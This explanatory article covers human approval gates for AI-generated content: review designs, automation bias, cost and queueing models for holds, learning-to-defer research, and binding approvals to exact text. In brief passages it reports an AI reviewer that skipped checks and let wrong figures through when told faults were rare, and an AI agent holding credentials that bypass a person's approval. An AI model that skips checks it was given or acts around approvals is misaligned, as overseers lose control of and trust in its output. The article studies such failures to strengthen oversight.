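# Human review checkpoints for AI-generated content, and the cost of holding too much

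## What a human review checkpoint is

A human review checkpoint, or approval gate, is a step at which AI-generated content is held until a person, or a rule that a person has approved, releases it. Many services now put one between a language model and the people who read or act on its output. For example, a teacher might ask an AI tool for a quiz on fractions. The tool writes ten questions with answers in a few seconds, but pupils cannot open the quiz until the teacher approves it.

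### The parts of a gate

The draft is the quiz as the tool wrote it. A program called an automated screen, often a second language model, may first check the draft for unsuitable language, a missing answer or a topic outside the syllabus. Anything that needs a person's decision then waits in a queue. The reviewer, here the teacher, has a fixed set of permitted actions. She can approve the quiz unchanged, edit it and approve the edited version, reject it, or take over by setting the draft aside and writing the quiz herself. Release is when pupils can first see the content, and it is hard to undo because a pupil who has learned a wrong method keeps it for a while. If the lesson starts while the quiz is still waiting, pupils get a fallback, which is a safe, prepared replacement such as last year's quiz.

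*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) specifies much the same parts for AI workflows that end in an irreversible action, such as publishing a translation. Each gate has a stated action to protect, a capability the reviewer must have, evidence the reviewer must see, and three permitted decisions (approve, edit and reject). Taking over, which is not among them, matters more where somebody is waiting for help, because a rejected reply leaves a pupil or a patient with no answer.

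A hold is a decision to delay or block the release of a piece of content. Either the screen or the teacher can make one. A conservative hold is based on weak suspicion. For example, the teacher might hold a quiz because question 7 might be ambiguous and she thinks releasing bad content is worse than delaying good content. A needless hold is a hold on content that was fit to release. A conservative hold may or may not be needless, and often nobody checks afterward whether the content was fit to release.

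The hold rate is the share of all drafted items that the screen or the reviewer holds, and anyone with the system's log can compute it. The catch rate is the share of faulty items reaching a reviewer that the reviewer corrects or rejects. It is much harder to measure because someone has to know which items were faulty, perhaps by planting errors or having a second expert reread a sample. It also excludes faulty items that never reach a reviewer, so a service can have an excellent catch rate even if its screen regularly lets bad content through.

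### Choices in the design

The size of that leak depends on which items a person checks. Under universal review, a person checks every item. Under selective review, an automated screen decides which items a person checks, which saves a good deal of attention but exposes the service to problems the screen cannot detect. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking AI-produced research results, uses selective review because no one can read every file that a large run produces. People review a claim when the checking tools disagree about it or return an inconclusive or negative result. The paper calls this triage, "not a guarantee", because a claim that every tool misreads in the same way will look correct. The fractions quiz has the same weakness if the screening model shares the drafting model's mistake about dividing by a half.

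A service can also base the amount of review on what is at stake. *AI-Generated Content Best Practices* (2025) is from 1EdTech, a consortium that writes technical standards for education software. It puts content that decides grades, placement or credentials in a high-risk tier, lesson plans and practice sets in a middle tier, and brainstorming or image descriptions in a low one. The high tier gets priority for expert review. The fractions quiz would be in the middle tier as practice, but in the high tier if its marks counted. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a critique drawn from policing, Relins and Birks (2026) worry about this dependence on use. A summary of an incident report can seem low-risk until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a safeguarding concern, and whoever assigned the tier may never learn of that use.

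A reviewer who works while the user waits delays every answer, but one who checks next week's lesson plans delays nobody if she finishes before the lesson. Reading content after release comes too late to be a checkpoint for that item, though it can improve later ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls the work of halting or changing single outputs before they do harm real-time oversight. In systemic oversight, people watch many outputs over days or weeks and then retrain the system or redesign the task. This can show patterns that no single review would, for instance that a tool writes easier quizzes for one group of pupils than for another.

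The person in charge can approve each item or approve rules in advance. A teacher might decide once that any quiz may go out if every question comes from the school's question bank. Bindschaedler and colleagues give a programming example in which changes that touch only listed documentation files may skip review if the automatic checks pass, but changes to login or encryption code must always be reviewed. They ask whoever writes such a rule to state which cases it covers, what its checks examine, which failures they don't cover and how to reverse a mistake. In their view, a history of reviewers agreeing with the rule is not enough to authorise it.

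British data protection law affects this choice when the content amounts to a decision about a person with legal or similarly significant effects. A grade or a benefits ruling may well qualify, but a practice quiz does not. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, such a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and extra safeguards apply. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft account of automated decision-making (ADM) by the national regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), requires the reviewer to come in before the decision takes effect, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limits and take the relevant data into account. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because no human is involved in the unchecked decisions. Designing the system does not count as involvement either.

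The ICO accepts that a machine can apply a rule without making the decision. When a shop decides which payment cards it takes and a machine applies the list, the shop made the decision. A language model that assesses someone's entitlement would presumably be making the decision itself, since the assessment involves evaluating the person. The law firm Arnold & Porter reports in *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) that the guidance was still a draft in August 2026, and expects a statutory code that courts must take into account.

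Choosing the reviewer involves more than seniority. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) restates for interface designers:

- Causal power: the reviewer can change what happens. Someone who can comment on a quiz but cannot stop it lacks this.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the system, the case and the effects of stepping in.
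- Self-control: she can act on her own judgment and keep her attention on the task, which gets harder late in a long queue.
- Fitting intentions: she wants the review to work. A bonus for every item cleared would pull the other way.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, has provisions that correspond to causal power, epistemic access and self-control. It has almost nothing that corresponds to fitting intentions, so a service could comply with the Act and still pay its reviewers to hurry.

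Epistemic access depends heavily on what the reviewer can see on the screen. A teacher checking a comprehension quiz needs the passage beside the questions, because an answer can read well even if the passage doesn't support it. The model's explanation is a poor substitute for the passage. Relins and Birks point to research in which models produced fluent explanations that did not reflect what had determined the output, and a reviewer cannot tell such explanations from sound ones by reading them.

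When a reviewer takes over a live case, the service needs a handoff, which transfers the case from the AI system to a named person along with the information needed to take it over. According to Gaube and colleagues, safe transfer depends on situational awareness, meaning a working grasp of what is going on. In a tutoring chat, the reviewer would need to know the pupil's question, everything the system has told the pupil, what the screen flagged and how long the pupil has been waiting. The handoff should name a person because a case assigned to "the team" can sit in a shared queue while each member assumes that another has it.

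### What an approval guarantees

A human review checkpoint can guarantee that nothing goes out without approval, but people often mistake this for a guarantee that what goes out is right.

The approval button in Co-Grader, an AI grading tool for schools, shows the difference between requiring approval and ensuring that someone has read the content. Gabriel Adamante, one of Co-Grader's founders, explains in Getting Smart's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Buzzword* that teachers must click to approve grades and feedback before sending them back to Google Classroom. The click amounts to a statement that the teacher has read everything. Software can require the click, and with more engineering can tie it to one exact text, but it cannot make the teacher read that text. The approval requirement also has a gap, because teachers can download the same grades and feedback as a PDF without approving anything.

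A person can follow an approval procedure without properly reviewing what they approve. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a hiring manager uses a tool that marks applicants red, amber or green. She was trained to review every score, but in practice she studies the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. Although she clicks to reject each red applicant, the ICO classes those rejections as solely automated.

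A procedural guarantee covers whether a review took place, while an outcome guarantee covers the quality of the content afterward. A reviewer who catches no faults still satisfies the procedural guarantee, and every fault goes out with a valid approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues state this limit for their own design, in which a valid record shows that an approval covered the action under the policy in force, but does not show whether the reviewer, the policy or the rule was right. Reviewers can also make a good draft worse by editing it.

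1EdTech suggests the label "GenAI-Dominant, Human-Supervised" for content that people review or approve without deep revision, but its first example is AI-generated quizzes that a learning platform publishes automatically. A pupil or parent who sees the label cannot tell whether a teacher read the quiz.

A service can measure its error rate after review, but no gate can strictly guarantee an outcome. Gaube and colleagues similarly define effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In handover, people step in when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, they find bad outputs and override them. In synergy, they correct bad outputs and leave good ones alone, so that person and system together do better than either would alone. A gate with many needless holds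 may do well at error detection and still fall short of synergy.

### Automation bias

Catch rates fall short of 100% partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. Psychologists knew about it long before language models from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines in places such as cockpits and control rooms. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and found two kinds of error among people using imperfect decision aids: omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid raised no alert, and commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's wrong advice. At the quiz gate, a teacher who skips question 4 because the screen did not flag it risks an omission error. If she approves a wrong answer key even though the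 textbook on her desk contradicts it, she makes a commission error.

Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training or instructions could not prevent it. They also found a related problem, complacency, in which operators monitor an automated system less closely. It occurred when other tasks competed for the operators' attention, and simple practice did not cure it. They explain both problems mainly in terms of attention. This evidence is older and concerns alarms and decision aids, so applying it to generated prose is an inference. The inference seems reasonable, because a reviewer with other work to do and a mostly reliable system is in much the same position as those operators. It suggests that a notice reminding teachers to check carefully will achieve less than a shorter review queue.

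### Green's objection, and what review still offers

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring human reviewers could do harm if they are this fallible. The paper surveys 41 policy documents, of which twenty restrict decisions made by a machine alone, fourteen stress the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output, which is what a reviewer at a checkpoint supplies.

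He argues first that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. They follow bad recommendations and override good ones, and explanations of the algorithm's reasoning have sometimes made them trust wrong outputs more. It is also odd to ask officials to check the predictions when agencies justify adopting algorithms by saying they predict better than those officials do. A right to human review after the decision does little to help, because the people already harmed have to make the complaint.

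Green's second point follows from this failure. He argues that oversight policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency that would otherwise have to defend a faulty algorithm can point to the official who reviews it, and the public gets a "false sense of security". When something goes wrong, that official takes the blame. Green gives the example of the Detroit police, who wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the department's leaders had chosen the system and the chief had put its error rate at 96%.

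Most of Green's evidence concerns scores and predictions. Relins and Birks argue that generated drafts are harder to oversee. An official reviewing a score adds context that the machine lacked, but one reviewing a generated analysis has to find errors in work she would otherwise have done herself. Verifying it properly means doing that work anyway, so she saves no time. As a general rule this looks too strong. Some drafts may be easier to check than predictions, since a teacher can work out three-quarters minus a half but a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will reoffend. Spotting a wrong answer key also usually takes less time than writing a quiz. Their argument is much closer to the truth for a summary of a long case file, where nobody can notice an omission without reading the file.

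Defenders of review can also appeal to responsibility. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) separates correctness from accountability, arguing that even an AI system that checked its own output perfectly would leave high-stakes uses without a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use. A gate supplies that person. Green's point about blame limits the value of this, because an approval means little if the reviewer could not have acted otherwise. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of human control in which people carry the responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. A teacher with a free half-hour to review ten questions has that agency, but she probably lacks it when she has two hundred pieces of essay feedback to clear before morning, even though her approval looks the same in both cases.

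Green acknowledges that review catches some errors. He cites an evaluation of a risk-scoring tool for child-welfare calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's mistakes. He also thinks better design could help, for example by having reviewers commit to a preliminary judgment before they see the algorithm's. But he objects to taking the benefit for granted. Under his proposal, an agency would have to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval, before it could use the algorithm.

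## What a stricter hold costs: errors, delay and reviewer attention

Much of the case that Green wants agencies to make for an approval gate consists of comparing the number of faults it stops with the reviewer time and delay it adds. Every hold adds both, but only a few holds stop a fault.

### When a hold pays

Let p be the chance that a particular draft is faulty, and L the loss if a faulty draft goes out. Releasing the draft unchecked then costs pL on average. Holding it costs h, which covers the reviewer's time and the user's wait. The service also still loses L if the draft is faulty and the reviewer misses the fault, which happens with probability p(1 − c) if c is the catch rate. So a hold pays when

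h + p(1 − c)L < pL, which rearranges to p > h/(cL).

Suppose that L = 100 and h = 2, so that a released fault does as much harm as fifty holds. If the reviewer catches 70% of faults, the threshold for holding a draft is 2/70, or 2.9%. If she catches 35%, it is 5.7%. A weaker reviewer therefore justifies fewer holds, even though a manager worried about missed faults might want her to review more drafts. A hold does the same harm whether or not she finds anything, so if she catches half as many faults, a draft must be twice as likely to contain one to justify a hold.

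A draft with a 5% chance of a fault still carries that risk when it falls under the 5.7% threshold, but the risk is too small to justify sending it to this reviewer. Most gates can also send the fallback without review. Suppose the fallback counts as a loss of 10 to the user because it answers the question less well. With a catch rate of 0.7, review then gives the lowest expected loss when the chance of a fault is between 2.9% and 26.7%. Above that range, the service should block the draft and send the fallback. With a catch rate of 0.35, the range shrinks to between 5.7% and 12.3%, so a service with weak reviewers should release more of its mildly suspicious drafts and block more of its very suspicious ones.

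The rule assumes the service knows p, which usually means someone has compared the screen's scores with the faults that experts later found. It also treats all faults as equally harmful and assumes that reviewers never spoil a good draft. The catch rate has to be measured, as it does for doctors who check AI-drafted replies to patients. h should include any trust that users lose when they wait for no reason. The weakest assumption is that h and c stay the same however many drafts the service holds. Held drafts compete for the same reviewers, so each extra hold can make reviews of the others slower and less careful.

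### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea dates to Chow (1957), who designed an optimal character-recognition system by giving weights to errors, rejections and correct answers, so that the machine could decline to read a doubtful character. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rejection rule and related the error rate to the rejection rate. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) restates the rule as abstaining when the expected loss from the best available answer exceeds the loss from abstaining. For a draft, this means a hold whenever pL > h, which is the hold threshold with a perfect reviewer.

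A missed fault and a user's wait can be hard to measure in the same units. Franc and colleagues consider two ways around this. A service can fix the error rate it will tolerate among released items and release as many as it can, or it can fix the share it wants to release and make the error rate as low as possible. They prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, in which the service releases items whose expected loss is below some threshold and withholds the rest. A manager who caps the hold rate at 15% has therefore set how much a released fault counts relative to a hold, even if she doesn't know the figure.

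In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied the reject option to deep networks. Coverage is the share of cases a system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. A risk-coverage curve shows how selective risk falls as the system answers fewer cases. Their method uses a sample of labelled cases to choose a confidence threshold that keeps selective risk below a chosen limit with high probability. On a standard set of small photographs, their network got about 6.5% of images wrong when it had to answer every time. When it declined about 21% of the images, it got 0.9% of the rest wrong. The guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the sample, and an advice service may not meet that condition if many users suddenly start asking about a new law.

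Selective risk does not measure what happens to the declined cases. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) includes them through a method called learning to defer. The model can pass a case to a human decision-maker, and training minimises the errors of the two together. The paper shows that the older reject option is the special case in which the human does equally well on every example. In its illustration, a model is poor at detecting non-pigmented melanoma, but the doctor is even worse, so the model should make the prediction anyway.

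The same reasoning gives a gate a separate threshold for each kind of fault. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of wrong dates, because the source is open beside the draft, but only 20% of omissions. With L = 100 and h = 2, a draft should be held for a possible wrong date if the chance of one is above 2.2%, but for a possible omission only if the chance is at least 10%. A screen that holds the drafts with the most uncertain scores can easily fill her queue with omissions she will probably miss.

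Such a system is hard to train directly because the number of wrong final decisions changes in jumps, which gives a training algorithm no slope to follow. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) provides a smooth substitute for this count. The substitute is consistent, meaning that with enough data, minimising it also minimises the real errors. The method still needs records of how experts decided past cases, and a new service won't have many.

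### A thousand drafts a day

A hypothetical service produces 1,000 drafts a day, 40 of them faulty. It can choose between two automated screens. The loose one catches 80% of faulty drafts and wrongly holds 10% of good ones. The strict one catches 95% and wrongly holds 40%. Reviewers check every draft the screen holds and catch 70% of the faulty ones.

| | Loose screen | Strict screen |
|---|---|---|
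| Faulty drafts held | 32 | 38 |
| Good drafts held | 96 | 384 |
| Total holds | 128 | 422 |
| Faulty share of held drafts | 25% | 9% |
| Faulty drafts the screen releases | 8 | 2 |
| Faulty drafts the reviewers miss | 9.6 | 11.4 |
| Faulty drafts that get out | 17.6 | 13.4 |

The strict screen has a lower selective risk, with faults in 0.35% of the drafts that skip review, compared with 0.92% under the loose screen. But selective risk doesn't count the faults that reviewers miss, which make up most of the faults that get out, and 85% of them under the strict screen. Even if a screen held all 40 faulty drafts, 12 would still get out because reviewers would miss 30% of them.

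The strict screen makes 294 extra holds. These contain 6 faulty drafts, of which reviewers catch 4.2, or one for every 70 extra holds. The fault rate among the extra drafts is about 2%, below the 2.9% threshold, so the extra strictness isn't worth it at L = 100 and h = 2. The total cost of holds and released faults is 2,016 a day with the loose screen and 2,184 with the strict one, compared with 4,000 with no gate. The strict screen becomes cheaper if a released fault costs more than 140, as it easily might in medicine. Better reviewing could also bring most of the benefit. If the catch rate under the loose screen rose from 0.7 to 0.8, 14.4 faulty drafts would get out, with no extra holds.

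The calculation so far uses a 70% catch rate whether reviewers read 128 drafts a day or 422. If the heavier load cuts the strict design's catch rate to 50%, its reviewers miss 19 faulty drafts, and 21 get out in total. That is more than under the loose screen, even though the reviewers read over three times as many drafts. The strict design loses its advantage once its catch rate falls below about 59%.

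### How long drafts wait

Suppose the reviewers can complete 450 reviews in an eight-hour day, or one every 64 seconds, and that drafts arrive at random. The reviewers can keep up with the drafts either screen holds. But a draft spends about 1.5 minutes waiting and being reviewed under the loose screen, and about 17 minutes under the strict one.

Both figures come from the formula W = 1/(m − a), where W is the average time a draft spends in the system, in working days, m is the number of reviews that can be done per day, and a is the number of drafts that arrive per day. On average, there are aW drafts in the system. A new draft has to wait for those to be reviewed and then for its own review. Each review takes 1/m of a day, so W = (aW + 1)/m, and solving for W gives the formula. The loose screen leaves spare capacity of 450 − 128 = 322 reviews a day, and 1/322 of an eight-hour day is 1.5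 minutes. The strict screen leaves only 28, which gives 17 minutes and an average of 15 drafts in the system.

Delay depends on spare capacity, the difference between the number of drafts reviewers can handle and the number they receive. Both numbers are large, so a small percentage change in either can greatly change the difference. If the service grows by 5%, the strict screen sends 443 drafts a day and the average time rises to about 70 minutes, while the average under the loose screen barely changes. At the original volume, hiring enough reviewers to add 10% capacity cuts the strict screen's average from 17 minutes to under 7. These are long-run averages for a queue that carries over from one day to the next, and a reviewer who starts each morning with an empty queue will see shorter waits at first.

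The simple formula also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are long. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses the more general Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which calculates the wait before review by multiplying the average review time by one factor for congestion and another for how much review times vary. If every review took exactly 64 seconds, the strict design's wait before review would halve, and the total would be about 9 minutes. If a few drafts took very long, the wait would grow. In one of the paper's examples, AI assistance cuts the average human time per task from 1 hour to 0.85 hours, but some errors get past the reviewer and come back later as long repair jobs, so tasks wait longer than under manual work unless the team is already busy.

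Repair work is a particular danger when reviewers have little spare capacity. If the same reviewers handle complaints about released faults, the strict design's queue grows without limit once each of its 13.4 escaped faults creates more than about two reviews' worth of extra work. For the loose design, with 17.6 escaped faults, the limit is about eighteen reviews' worth per fault.

Reviewers can shorten a queue by hurrying. Bartolucci and Vivo treat checking as a search with diminishing returns, where each extra minute reduces the chance that a fault is still unfound by a constant proportion. Under that model, a reviewer who catches 70% of faults would catch 50% if she cut her checking time by about 42%. If the strict design's reviewers did this, drafts would spend only 1.3 minutes in the system, and 21 faulty ones would get out each day. The strict design would then be roughly as fast as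 the loose one, but it would do worse on errors too.

Tiredness could have a similar effect even if nobody hurries. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, point out that earlier deferral methods assume constant human accuracy. They trained a system that also tracks how many cases the expert has already handled, and it beat those methods on image classification at every workload they tested. But their experts were simulated, and their accuracy rose briefly and then declined along a curve the researchers had chosen. The experiment therefore shows how to adapt to a known pattern of fatigue, but gives no evidence that a real reviewer's catch rate would fall from 0.7 to 0.5.

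### Thresholds that move with the queue

If a hold delays everyone behind it, h depends on how many drafts are already waiting. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models this as a fixed fee for each review plus a delay cost that rises with the length of the queue. Suppose h is 2 when the queue is empty and grows by 0.2 for each draft in the system. With 15 drafts in the system, h is 5, and the hold threshold for a reviewer with a catch rate of 0.7 rises from 2.9% to 7.1%. A draft with a 5% chance of a fault should then go to a reviewer if the queue is empty, but straight to the user if there are 15 drafts in the system.

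Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, worked out a rule of this kind for social media, where Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month. They criticise the usual practice of sending posts to reviewers when a harm score falls between two fixed thresholds, because the numbers of posts and available reviewers change through the day. Their rule sends a post to review if the expected loss from relying on the AI's decision outweighs the congestion the post would add to the queue, which they estimate by counting similar posts already waiting. They prove that sending all posts or none to reviewers does much worse when posts stay online for a long time. In their setting, though, a harmful post may stay visible while it waits. A draft at an approval gate stays hidden, so a delay harms the person waiting for it but doesn't expose anyone to its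 faults.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, did the same for answers from language models. Their best policy defers an answer when the expected harm from an error outweighs the effort of reviewing it plus the extra congestion the deferral will cause later. In tests on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts could finish each question before the next arrived, but it became essential once they fell behind. The researchers assume experts are always right, so with real reviewers the threshold should be higher still.

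They also give a good argument for conservative holds in the early days of a service. The system can learn whether an answer was right only if someone reviews it. If a few early answers of some type happen to be correct, the system may start releasing that type unchecked, and reviewers may never discover that it is unreliable. Their algorithm therefore assumes the lowest accuracy that fits the evidence so far, so it holds more answers at first and fewer as reviews accumulate. A needless hold may well be worthwhile as a measurement in the first week, but probably not a year later.

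Bartolucci and Vivo derive a similar threshold from the reviewer's side. A rational reviewer checks a draft only if its risk exceeds the congestion cost of her time divided by the product of her skill and the loss from a missed error. When the queue grows, she should skip more drafts and spend less time on the ones she does check. In one of their examples, a shift toward riskier drafts raises this threshold from about 11% to 33%, because the extra checking adds to the congestion. Less careful review under load can therefore be a rational response to limited time, as well as a result of automation bias. It still harms users, because busy periods such as the end of a financial quarter are often risky too. A rule that accounts for the queue makes the best use of a fixed number of reviewers, but a service could misuse it to justify having too few.

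Reviewers could also save time by checking only part of each item. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. A language model assessed ten aspects of each paper, such as originality and clarity, and the task was to predict the average score reviewers had given. Adding human judgments on three well-chosen aspects made the predictions almost as accurate as adding them on all ten. Human input helped most on aspects where human judgments varied in ways the model failed to track and where this variation affected the score. A model that was always too generous by the same amount needed little human help, because a simple correction would fix it.

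The human judgments in this study came from a language model that had read the published reviews, so they were closer to the final scores than fresh judgments would be. An incomplete check also matters less when predicting an average score than when approving a draft. If a reviewer checks only three sections of a benefits letter, a wrong deadline in the fourth goes out with her approval.

### When faults are rare

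A strict screen also makes faulty drafts rarer among those reviewers see, at one in eleven held drafts compared with one in four under the loose screen. People miss more targets in visual search when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too.

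Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion, which is how much evidence they want before they report a target, became much stricter, by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, which is how well they can tell targets from everything else, did not reliably change. Professionals showed no reliable difference from novices. The true shift in criterion is probably somewhat smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts.

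The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also caused more false alarms, which would mean more needless holds at a review checkpoint. Adding reviewers may not be enough either. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), pooling several people's judgments of an image usually reduced errors, but it did not reduce misses in a condition where individuals missed more than half of the rare targets.

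It seems to be an open question whether these findings apply to people who review AI-generated text. The experiments used letters, shapes, luggage scans and medical images, and usually told people what to look for, but a text reviewer may not be able to describe the faults in advance. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and a reviewer at a checkpoint seldom learns what she missed. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead start to count milder cases as targets when real ones become scarce. A reviewer who did this would miss fewer faults but send back more good drafts over trivial points.

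Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of faults for a reason unrelated to perception. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who knows how often the drafts are faulty and stops checking when another minute is no longer worthwhile. In its main example, the worker lets through faults in about 0.85% of drafts, however good the drafting model is, until it becomes good enough that the worker skips checking altogether. The catch rate therefore falls as the drafts improve, from about 97% when a quarter of them are faulty to 91% when 9% are and 15% when 1% are. A better drafting model would save this worker time, but users would see just as many faults.

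Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When its instructions gave the true rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When they put the rate at 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of all the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Also telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified did not help much. The experiment provides little evidence about people and wasn't designed to detect a low-prevalence effect, but it shows that a drafting tool's good reputation can weaken the review of its work, at least when the reviewer is another model.

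A service could make faults more common in the queue by planting faulty drafts, but these also take up reviewers' time. To bring the strict screen's queue back to one faulty draft in four, the service would have to plant about 90 a day, and its reviewers have time for only 28 more drafts.

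## Binding an approval to the exact text approved

A reviewer's correction helps the user only if the corrected version is the one published. Suppose an AI tool drafts a math worksheet with an answer key that wrongly lists 3/8 as larger than 0.4. The teacher corrects the key and clicks "approve." An hour later, a program posts the worksheet on the class page.

The worksheet can change in that hour without anyone noticing. A formatting step might rebuild the answer key from the original draft and bring the mistake back. The school may also have an older program that posts homework every Friday without an approval step. If a parent complains, the log might contain only the teacher's name and a time, so nobody can tell which version she approved or whether she had the textbook page in front of her. Some police software does not even keep the AI's draft.

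Bindschaedler and colleagues trace these problems to the separation of approval from the power to act. A programmer who approved a colleague's change on GitHub, a code-sharing site, typically used the same login to put it into effect. An AI agent can hold that login while a person reviews the change somewhere else, so the person's approval no longer controls what the agent can do. In the researchers' design, the guarded commit, software checks the approval just before an action that is hard to undo.

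### How a guarded commit works

When the tool starts on a worksheet, before the teacher sees anything, a program called the transaction manager records which version of the school's approval policy is in force and where the ledger currently ends. The ledger is a list of approvals that programs can add to but cannot alter. The manager then locks the plan, a map of every route from drafting to publication, and a validator checks that each route includes the right kind of approval.

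When the draft reaches the teacher, the system saves a snapshot of the evidence she must see, such as the draft, the textbook page and the results of any automatic checks. It also records which version of the review screen displayed them. Each item gets a hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing even one character produces a different code, so an inspector can later confirm that the stored textbook page is the one the teacher had on her screen.

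The teacher corrects question 7 and approves the corrected worksheet. The new ledger entry records her decision, her authority to make it, the policy version and the time. It also records hashes of the AI's draft, her change and the corrected worksheet. Before adding the entry, the system applies her change to the draft and checks that the result matches the corrected worksheet exactly.

Only one component, the commit adapter, has the password for the class page. The drafting tool can ask the adapter to publish the worksheet but cannot publish it directly. The adapter agrees only if four conditions hold:

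- Path coverage: the worksheet followed a route on the validated map and received the approval which that route requires. If worksheets on sensitive topics need the head of department's approval, the class teacher's approval does not count for them.
- Fixed policy: the approval was given under the policy version and ledger position that the manager noted at the start. A worksheet cannot start under one policy and finish under another.
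- Identity of the text: the worksheet about to go out has the same hash as the approved one. The version with the old answer key would fail this check.
- Valid reuse: if the approval relies on an earlier decision or a standing rule, that decision or rule must cover the present case.

If the tool produces the same worksheet again next year, the system can reuse the teacher's earlier approval, provided that the policy version is the same, her authority still meets the requirement, and the two cases match exactly apart from trivial differences such as line endings. It then writes a new entry that points to her decision. The system cannot reuse an approval that was itself made by reuse, so every approval leads back to a person's decision or a rule in the policy.

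If any condition fails, the adapter does not publish, and usually a person has to look again. Some of these holds will be unnecessary. If a colleague removes a stray comma after the teacher has approved the worksheet, the hash changes and she has to approve it again. This takes seconds if the screen shows her only the comma, but if it shows the whole worksheet, she will either reread ten questions or, perhaps more likely, approve it without reading.

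The guarantee holds only if no other program can publish, which the design assumes and each school would have to arrange. The design also allows only one approver per gate, so it does not cover a worksheet that both the teacher and the head of department must approve. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the design adds little where a system already keeps equivalent records and checks them.

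### Tests on past decisions

The researchers tested the validator on 999 artificial workflows. Some were sound, and others had a missing gate, the wrong kind of gate or a gate that covered only some of the routes. The validator accepted every sound workflow and rejected every faulty one. This is good evidence that it finds the kinds of fault its designers planted, but the test did not cover the adapter or the security of a real school's passwords.

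They also rebuilt approval records from 271,035 public traces of people's decisions about AI-written code, machine-translated Wikipedia passages and suggestions from a writing assistant. They simulated which reviews the system could have skipped by reusing an earlier decision or applying a rule, then compared the results with people's actual decisions.

| | Traces | Reviews skipped by reuse alone | Reviews skipped by reuse and rules | Share of all skipped reviews in which the person had decided differently |
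|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 33,056 | 0.9% | 8.5% | about 1% |
| Wikipedia translation | 236,532 | 16.8% | 25.0% | about 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 72.0% (no rule) | about 38% |

The reuse figures are probably too high for a real service, because the public traces contain no proof of the reviewers' authority and some reuses would fail a check for it. For code, exact matches were so rare that reuse saved almost nothing. Most of the savings there came from a rule that skipped review for documentation changes, with very little disagreement.

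The translation rule did much worse. It let a passage skip review if it was short, came from a subject area declared low-risk, and passed automatic checks of its structure and terminology. This reduced review by 8.2 percentage points, or about 19,400 passages, but people had edited about 12,300 of those passages, or 63%. The problem was easy to locate because each ledger entry records which rule released the passage. The researchers call the rule unsafe on its own and treat the result as a stress test.

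### Why an edit is not always an error

The traces show only that a person changed the text, so disagreement is a proxy for error. The rule would be indefensible if every one of those edits had corrected an error. The researchers searched all 25,004 disagreements among skipped translation reviews for known patterns. They found that people had smoothed awkward wording in 1,768 cases, moved phrases in 1,531 and changed a specialist term in 145. The other 86% remain unclassified, and nobody checked the accuracy of the labels.

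When the system reused a decision on an identical source passage in the same language pair, the later reviewer had decided differently about 32% of the time. Two translators can easily word a sentence differently without either being wrong, and the machine's drafts may also have differed.

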